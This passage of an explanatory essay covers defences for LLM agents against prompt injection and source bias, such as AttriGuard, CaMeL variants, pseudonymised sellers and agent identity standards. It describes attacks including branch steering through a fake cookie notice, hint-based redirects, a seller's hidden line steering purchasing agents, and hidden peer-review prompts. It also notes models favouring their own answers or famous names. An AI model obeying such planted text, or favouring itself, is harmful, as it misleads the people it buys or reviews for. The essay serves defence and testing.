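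Among other successors, *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify a plan before it runs, and *Flowsh* (2026) brings information-flow control to the command shell, which many coding agents use.

### Asking what caused an action

AttriGuard, which He and colleagues released in March 2026, lets the agent read everything and then tests each action it proposes. If the user's request is the reason for the action, the agent should still propose it when the text from outside has lost its power to give orders. The test has four steps:

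1. The agent reads the tool output as usual and proposes a tool call.
2. Another model rewrites the tool output. It turns code-like structures into sentences and commands into descriptions, so that an order to send a report becomes a remark that the page calls for one to be sent. A stricter setting also weakens arguments of the form "because of this, you must do that".
3. The agent chooses again, with the same record of its past actions but the rewritten texts.
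4. If the same call appears, the harness carries it out. If the agent no longer calls that tool, the harness blocks the original call. If it calls the tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

None of the four types of fixed attack in the study succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 67% of harmless tasks, and under attack it took 32 seconds per task, about a fifth of CaMeL's time. With Llama 3.3 70B, the completion rate fell from 60% to 54%.

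AttriGuard can't guarantee that attacks will fail, because the agent still reads untrusted text. He and colleagues therefore also tested it against attackers who knew how it worked and had up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. The other defences in this test, which didn't include CaMeL, failed in 25% to 82% of cases.

All the successful attacks aimed to get the agent to visit a certain website. The attackers removed the command and left a hint that the site had more detailed information. The agent followed the hint as it would any useful link, and the rewriting made no difference because the text contained no command to weaken.

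Osko's line would probably be a hard case too. After rewriting, the page only reports that purchasing agents should choose Osko's offer, and the agent might order from Tarnlight instead. But both orders use the same tool, so the judging model has to decide whether the order from Osko fits the task. That order does meet the manager's request for sixty lamps by the end of the month.

### Recovering the author from the text

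A harness may lose its records, or somebody may paste text from the system into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encode the identity of the agent that wrote a text in its wording. Each agent has its own secret key. Whenever the agent chooses the next token, the key and the preceding words make some tokens slightly more likely. In two tests of arithmetic and school mathematics, this had no significant effect on accuracy.

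An auditor who has all the keys can then check how well each stretch of text fits each agent. If x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the pattern of agent a, the score for a window of w tokens starting at position t is

f(t, a) = (1/w) × the sum of x_j(a) over the window

The agent with the highest score probably wrote that stretch. The auditor looks for lasting changes in the gap between the two highest scores to find where one agent stopped and another began.

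In conversations between four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got less than 33% right. The marks helped less with finding whose mistake had caused a failure. When the agents' names were removed from the transcripts, existing methods identified the responsible agent in at most 4% of cases. Adding the marks raised this to between 22% and 24%, compared with 33% to 54% when the names were left in.

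The marks work only if every agent cooperates, and Nian and colleagues don't consider attackers who forge or remove them. Heavy rewriting also degrades the marks, so a harness that paraphrases texts to disguise their style would destroy the auditor's evidence unless it kept the originals. A mark identifies the agent that produced the words, which may not be the source of the idea. If the second agent repeats a false claim from Osko's page, the auditor will find the second agent's mark on the claim.

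### Commanding and persuading

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between control flow and data flow, which explains the limits of these systems. A program's *control flow* is which actions it can take, in what order and under what conditions. Its *data flow* is the values that fill in those actions and decide whether the conditions hold. Splitting the planner from the reader keeps untrusted text from changing the control flow, so instructions on a page can no longer redirect the agent in that way, but the page still supplies the data.

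Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner has to plan for whatever might appear on the screen, so its programs average about 40 branches, versus fewer than 4 on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

They then attacked it without giving it any new instructions. Many of the planner's programs include a branch for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The reader reported a cookie notice, the program followed that branch, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. A policy on labels is little help, because the effect of "click here" depends on what is on the screen. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying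 code, or asking a second model to confirm what the reader saw, makes the attack harder, but the researchers found ways around both defences.

The same weakness exists where actions have clear meanings. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the reader to write an empty summary. The agent then sends the empty summary to the right person, and every check passes. Attacks on Randori succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, and in both the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, FIDES and another recent system also failed in cases where the text does its damage through its content. They regard this as a limit of information-flow control in general. AttriGuard (He et al.) is not meant to stop such cases, or attacks that only change what an agent writes, such as its review of a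 paper.

In the lamp case, if the planner asks the reader which of the three offers is best, Osko's line may still persuade it to answer "Offer 2", which is a valid answer. The company can prevent this by having the reader extract the facts from each page separately and letting the program compare them. Osko's page then can't affect what the reader reports about Tarnlight. But Osko can still claim that its lamps last twice as long, and if the manager cares about lifespan, a person or a model has to decide whether to believe the claim.

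Deference bias passes the checks in the same way. If the reader sees the shops' names and picks the marketplace, the order is allowed, because the plan called for a choice between three offers and the marketplace's account is in the register. A trust label can't correct the choice, because it records whether a value may direct an action. An honest shop's page gets the same U as a dishonest one's.

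## What should each part of an agent system be told about sources?

Even when software controls every payment, a model usually has to compare the offers, and information about the sellers can affect its choice. A company could show its models all the information the harness has about a source, none of it, or only part of it, with the rest available only to the software.

### Show everything, strip everything, or split the facts

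Agent systems tend to show the model everything about a source when nobody decides what to show. This gives the model its best chance of noticing that a command came from a web page, and lets it use a seller's reputation when an offer leaves something out. OpenAI's advice to consider how trustworthy a tool and a counterparty are only works if the model can see both. But showing everything also leads to deference bias, and telling the model to ignore the names does little to reduce it. Security methods mostly need the rank and the channel, but a web address also reveals the name.

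Removing all information about sources helps a model compare offers fairly, but leaves it to guess which demands it must obey. Supporters of hiding sources propose removing less. Choi and colleagues remove only the labels that distinguish an agent's own answer from its peer's. They want to separate the influence of identity signals from that of the reasoning, so that a designer can control or remove it, without eliminating those signals altogether. In a debate about a mathematics question, removing these labels does little harm, because no agent can spend money or is required to follow instructions in another's answer.

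If the company splits the facts, the models see rank and channel, with pseudonyms in place of names, and the harness keeps the full record. This should keep the comparison fair and protect the chain of command. However, the company has more software to maintain, and a mistake in matching pseudonyms to shops could send money to the wrong shop. The model also can't use any helpful knowledge it has about a shop unless the harness supplies it in another form.

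Parts of this design already work separately. Microsoft's FIDES keeps trust labels in software. The judge that Song and colleagues used to check requirements worked well without source names, so hiding them seems to do little harm in that task.

The case for the whole design is an inference from separate results. Choi et al. and Song et al. measured bias, and the tests of FIDES, CaMeL and IH-Challenge measured resistance to attacks, but none measured both. *Control Illusion* comes closest because it tested real rank and claimed status on the same models, but it included no attacks in tool output and no agent that could act.

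### Five components and four facts

An agent system can give different facts to different components. The table adds a judge to the planner and the reader. The judge compares the options. The action check and the audit log are ordinary software.

| Component | Authority level | Channel | Name or reputation | Self or peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Show: the operator's limit outranks the manager's request | Show: the plan should take bank details from company records, not from a web page | Hide, unless the manager names a shop: the plan should work for any seller | Show: a colleague's message must not pass for the planner's own plan |
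| Reader | Show that the page has none: a command could still change what the reader extracts | Show: a price in an advert means something different from a price on an invoice | Hide: finding a price doesn't require knowing whose it is | Show that the text comes from outside: it could imitate the reader's own reasoning |
| Judge of options | Show: the manager's criteria count and a seller's don't | Show as a type, such as "seller's claim" or "company record": these deserve different weight | Replace with a pseudonym and checked facts: a famous name can outweigh a better offer | Hide: an assessment isn't better because the judge wrote it |
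| Action check | Use in full: a payment needs approval from someone entitled to give it | Use in full: bank details from a web page should stop the payment | Use in full: the money has to reach a real company | Use in full: each agent has its own permissions |
| Audit log | Record: it shows whose instruction the agent followed | Record: it lets an investigator trace an injected line | Record, with the key to the pseudonyms: it shows whether one shop wins too often | Record: it shows which agent made a mistake |

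The harness can meet the requirements in the last column together, although they seem to conflict. The reader needs to know that a text came from outside, while the judge shouldn't know which assessment is its own. The harness can put the agent's earlier note and the second agent's assessment in identical quoted blocks, labelled "Assessment A" and "Assessment B", in random order. Both then count as material to judge. This removes the trust that a model gives to its own words without extending that trust to the other agent's.

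Labels don't guarantee that a model keeps track of who said what. One transcript from Choi and colleagues shows that an agent can mistake its peer's opinion for its own even when both are labelled. The question was which lymph nodes to examine first in a man with cancer at the tip of the tongue. The agent had correctly chosen the nodes under the chin, while its peer had chosen nodes deeper in the neck. With the labels, the agent wrote "I mentioned" before repeating its peer's claim, and it ended with the peer's wrong answer. Without the labels, it kept its correct answer.

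The log should include source names partly because companies may use it for training. Song and colleagues warn that training an agent on its own selections could strengthen its preferences. They trained small models on product pairs in which Amazon had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose Amazon 78% to 83% of the time when the products were equally suitable. A developer can balance such data only by knowing which shop each product came from.

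### The lamp order under the split policy

As before, the harness labels the marketplace, Osko and Tarnlight as Offers 1, 2 and 3. It makes the same replacements in the second agent's assessment, which recommends Tarnlight by name.

1. The planner reads the operator's rules and the manager's request. It writes a program that collects a price and a delivery date for each offer, drops any offer that is late or over €3,500, and compares the rest.
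2. The reader extracts the price and the date from each page separately. Osko's line about purchasing agents fits neither field, so the program never receives it.
3. The judge receives three rows of facts, the company's own delivery records and two unsigned assessments. It chooses Offer 3, at €2,940 for sixty lamps.
4. The action check places the order with Tarnlight and pays the account in the supplier register after someone confirms delivery.
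5. The log stores each value with its origin, the key to the pseudonyms, and the choice.

If the manager cares only about price and date, the judge can be one line of code that compares them, so the shop's identity can't bias the result. A model is useful when the criteria are harder to write down, such as whether a lamp suits an old reading room.

The register can bring back the advantage of a famous name. If Tarnlight isn't in it, the payment fails, and a hurried manager may buy from the marketplace after all. A list of approved suppliers favours established sellers just as a model's preference does, although people can read the list and argue about it. The company would need a quick way for a person to check and add a new shop, or it would only move the bias from the judge to the action check.

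### Giving the judge a track record without a name

The harness can pass on evidence of a shop's reliability without its name by attaching a delivery record to each offer.

A simple percentage would be unfair to new shops and too generous to lucky ones. Suppose shops in general deliver on time 90% of the time, and the company gives that average as much weight as ten orders. For a shop with k punctual deliveries out of n, the estimate is

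(k + 9) / (n + 10)

In the invented example, the marketplace has delivered on time in 57 of 60 orders, which gives 66/70, or 94%. Osko has managed 2 of 4, which gives 11/14, or 79%. Tarnlight has no record, so it gets the average of 90%.

The marketplace charges €540 more than Tarnlight for the whole order and is about 4.3 percentage points more likely to deliver on time. Paying extra makes sense only if a late delivery would cost the company more than about €12,600. A late delivery of desk lamps is unlikely to cost that much, though a late delivery of parts that keep a factory running might. A judge that pays the extra €540 without such a reason gives the marketplace's name more weight than its record justifies.

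A precise record can also reveal the supplier's name. If only one supplier has 60 past orders, "57 of 60" identifies it to any model that has seen the company's files. The program can calculate with the exact figures and give the judge a rounded estimate.

### Pseudonyms that last and pseudonyms that change

A pseudonym has to stay the same at least throughout a single decision. If Osko's page is "Offer 2" in one message and "Offer 3" in the next, the judge can't tell whether two claims come from the same seller. It's harder to say whether the pseudonym should also stay the same from one order to the next.

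A lasting pseudonym, such as "Supplier 7", lets the agent learn from experience, but it might also bias the agent as a real name can. Training gave models a preference for the invented name Kelto. An agent that repeatedly reads good reports about Supplier 7 in its own memory might develop a similar preference, although notes in memory may not have the same effect as training.

A pseudonym that changes with every order prevents this kind of recognition, but it also prevents the agent from using its own past experience with a seller. Similarly, in Choi and colleagues' anonymized debate prompt, "Agent Opinion 1" may be a different agent in the next round, so agents can't defer to a peer out of habit or notice that the same peer has been wrong three times in a row.

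The harness can avoid the choice by keeping a permanent identity for each source in software and giving the judge a fresh pseudonym with a current track record. The software then stores the past orders and can use them consistently in its calculations. A shop with a bad record could still register again under another name, which would raise Osko's estimate from 79% to 90% under the formula above. To prevent that, the company would have to tie the record to something harder to replace, such as a business registration number or a bank account. These measures don't hide a source that the model recognises by its style.

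### Claims that nobody can check

Hiding names does the most harm where the name is the only evidence. Supplying a missing price makes models rely less on the retailer's name, but Song and colleagues point out that such information is usually missing because it isn't available. A harness can write "price not stated" in the row and have the program ask the seller or drop the offer. Song and colleagues didn't test whether writing "not stated" would be enough to stop a model from guessing.

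Unverifiable claims are more dangerous, because a seller can choose what to claim. Suppose Osko says its lamps last twice as long as the others. They cost €6 more than Tarnlight's, but if the claim is true, each one saves the company from buying a second lamp for €49. The extra €6 is worth paying if the claim has more than a 6/49 (about 12%) chance of being true. A judge that gives every unchecked claim a 20% chance would buy from Osko, and a rival could win the next order by promising lamps that last three times as long.

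The judge should therefore see the claim marked as "seller's claim, not checked", and the program should give it no points in the comparison. If the claim is promising, the company can still check it, for example by asking Osko for an enforceable guarantee or a laboratory test report. The action check would then need the real names to confirm that the laboratory exists and issued the report, while the judge would need only the words "confirmed by an independent test".

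### Sources with a known bad record

If a seller has taken money and delivered nothing, the harness should remove its offer before the judge sees the list. The judge might ignore a warning in its context, and hiding the seller's name without removing the offer would give that seller the same chance as the others. The harness also has to track where text came from, because the second agent may have copied a claim from the blocked seller's page.

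A blocklist is a judgement about names, so it can be unfair in the same ways. Each entry should have a reason and a review date, and the log should record the offers that the list removed. Without that record, anyone checking the judge's choices for bias would not see a shop that lost every sale because of one mistaken complaint.

Osko's hidden instruction is an attempt to manipulate purchasing agents, which is evidence about the seller's honesty. But if the harness automatically blocked every seller whose page contained such an instruction, a competitor could get Tarnlight blocked by posting the same instruction as a customer review on Tarnlight's page. The harness could instead ignore the instruction, keep the offer for now, and ask a person to find out who wrote it.

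### Hidden prompts in peer review

Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, because famous authors may get better reviews. Some reviewers now use language models to help them read papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, hidden in white text or tiny type. Some of the instructions asked for positive reviews only.

Hiding the authors' names does nothing to stop such an instruction, which works just as well in an anonymous paper. Marking the manuscript as untrusted doesn't reveal the authors either. The two protections concern different facts, so a conference can use both:

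1. The submission system stores the authors' names and gives the paper a number.
2. It removes names and institutions from the text, the file name and the file's metadata.
3. It compares the text in the file with what a person would see on the page, and flags any difference.
4. It gives the model the visible text as untrusted content, and puts the conference's review questions in a higher-ranking message.
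5. It uses the stored names to keep a paper away from its authors' colleagues, and to find the authors if they have broken the rules.

Trust labels can't stop a manuscript from influencing the review, because the review is supposed to depend on it. A visible sentence that praises the paper's "exceptional rigour" would pass the comparison in step 3, so a human reviewer would have to check whether the experiments support the praise.

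Some researchers who hid prompts in their papers defended them as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. The hidden text would still bias any review that a model wrote from the paper. The conference should treat the text as untrusted whatever the motive, and let people who can see the authors' names decide whether there was misconduct.

### Anonymous answers in the LLM Council

LLM Council, a small app that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2025, has several models answer the same question and then rank one another's answers. A "Chairman" model writes the final reply, according to Karpathy's description in Language Log's *LLM Council*. The default members were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The app hides the models' identities during the ranking so that a model "can't play favorites", according to a copy of the project's README on RepoMind.

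VirtusLab's *LLM Council* adds that the answers carry labels such as "Response A", and argues that this forces the models to judge content instead of brand. "Forces" is too strong, because a model may still recognise an answer's style or prefer answers like its own. VirtusLab also reports that each model ranks its own answer along with the others, whereas the README mentions only the other models' answers.

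Suppose each of the four models in a council ranks all four models' answers, and the software averages the rankings. A model that moves its own answer from last place to first improves that answer's average by three-quarters of a place, which could decide a close contest. The software can leave out each model's ranking of its own answer, but only because it kept a record of who wrote each one. This removes direct self-preference even if the models recognise their own style.

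The README mentions anonymity only for the ranking. If the Chairman sees which model wrote which answer, a preference for a famous model could still affect the final reply. A cautious design would give the Chairman the same pseudonyms and show the user the real names afterwards.

The members of a council that only answers questions have little need for a chain of command. But an answer could contain a sentence such as "rank this response first", perhaps copied from a web page, so the harness should present the answers as quoted data and put the ranking instructions in a higher-priority message. If the council could also place orders, it would need the action check as well.

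### What identity standards would reveal to a model

Standards bodies are working on the part of the record that belongs in software. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (OpenID Foundation, October 2025) describes existing ways to secure agents and sets out an agenda for the remaining problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies.

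The NIST proposal covers how a system identifies an agent, what the agent may do, on whose behalf it acts, and how to log its actions. It also includes tracking where prompts and data come from, to help decide which actions to allow. One standard it lists is OAuth, which gives a program a token for limited access to a service. In the lamp case, a token might record that the purchasing agent acts for the manager and may order up to €3,500 of goods. The ordering system would check the token before accepting an order.

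The model doesn't need to read that token. If it could, text on a web page might persuade it to pass the token on. It also doesn't need a verified name to compare offers, and verification could make deference bias worse. A badge can prove that an assessment came from a well-known company's agent, but a model might take the badge as a sign that the assessment is right.

Booth and colleagues ask companies what information an agent's identity should include, and whether that information should be fixed or change with the task. This resembles the choice between lasting and changing pseudonyms, and the answer can differ by component, with a fixed identity for the log and a temporary one for the judge. They don't ask which identity information should enter the model's context. A company could therefore follow the resulting guidance and still show every name to the model that compares the offers.

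The project would also leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. If Tarnlight used its own sales agent to negotiate with the purchasing agent, the company would have to decide for itself how to identify the sales agent and how far to trust it.

This work is at an early stage. In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the detailed answers agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have put in place. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that NIST is planning a demonstration project. Based on those responses, NIST has also warned that many of the weaknesses in how companies identify agents have troubled identity management for decades.

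### Four tests for a designer

A company can test whether its system separates these facts properly. It should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because source preferences vary even among one developer's models. In Song and colleagues' shopping searches, GPT-5.4-nano scored eBay 18 points below the average site, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored it 23 points above.

The designer takes pairs of equally good offers and shows each pair four times, in both orders with the original names and in both orders with the names swapped. The table shows which name each of three imaginary judges would choose when comparing two lamps.

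| Shown first | Shown second | Always prefers lamp 1 | Always picks the first | Always picks the marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp 1, marketplace | Lamp 2, Tarnlight | Marketplace | Marketplace | Marketplace |
| Lamp 2, Tarnlight | Lamp 1, marketplace | Marketplace | Tarnlight | Marketplace |
| Lamp 1, Tarnlight | Lamp 2, marketplace | Tarnlight | Tarnlight | Marketplace |
| Lamp 2, marketplace | Lamp 1, Tarnlight | Tarnlight | Marketplace | Marketplace |

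Preferences for a lamp or a position cancel out, leaving only a preference for a name. The result is the share of choices that went to the marketplace's name minus the share that went to Tarnlight's. With n pairs from separate requests, the margin of error is at most about 196/√n percentage points, so with 400 pairs the margin is at most about 10 points.

The system fails if the gap is larger than the company is willing to accept. It should pass only if the whole range of plausible values for the gap falls within that limit. Finding no significant gap isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one. Song and colleagues likewise note that their "neutral" label for a site means there was too little evidence of a preference, not that the preference was zero. Every model in their own name-swap test showed a clear gap in shopping, so a designer should expect a system that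 shows names to fail.

To test how shop names affect the system's choices, the designer can run the same orders with real names and with pseudonyms, using cases where the best choice is known. In some cases, the best choice should depend on the seller's record, such as when a shop makes a cheap offer but often delivers late. If the system chooses worse with pseudonyms, the harness has hidden useful evidence and should supply it as a checked fact. If the system still prefers certain shops with pseudonyms, the text may reveal which shops they are, or their offers may differ in a way the designer missed.

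To test whether the system trusts false claims of authority, the designer adds a sentence to one offer saying that a senior manager has approved it, then moves the sentence to each of the other offers in turn. The system fails if its choice moves with the sentence. The designer should also have the real manager approve an offer through the proper channel. A system that ignores this approval too has also failed, because it is rejecting claims of approval without checking where they came from.

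In one test, the designer puts a command and a false bank account on a web page and asks a second agent to summarise the page for the purchasing agent. The system fails if the purchasing agent obeys the command or pays the account. Even if it does neither, the system fails if the log lists the second agent as the only source, because a later attack could use the same gap. A variation tests belief. The second agent repeats a claim from Osko's page, and the judge should give the claim no more weight than if the judge had read it only once.

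Running all four tests on the same agent would supply the evidence that the split policy lacks. The designer could build four versions, with names shown or hidden, and with rank and channel markers present or absent. Each version would be measured for its preference for names, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks completed. If the split policy is right, hiding the names should reduce the preference without letting more attacks through. If more attacks succeed, the models were using the names to recognise untrusted text, and the harness would have to mark that text some other way.
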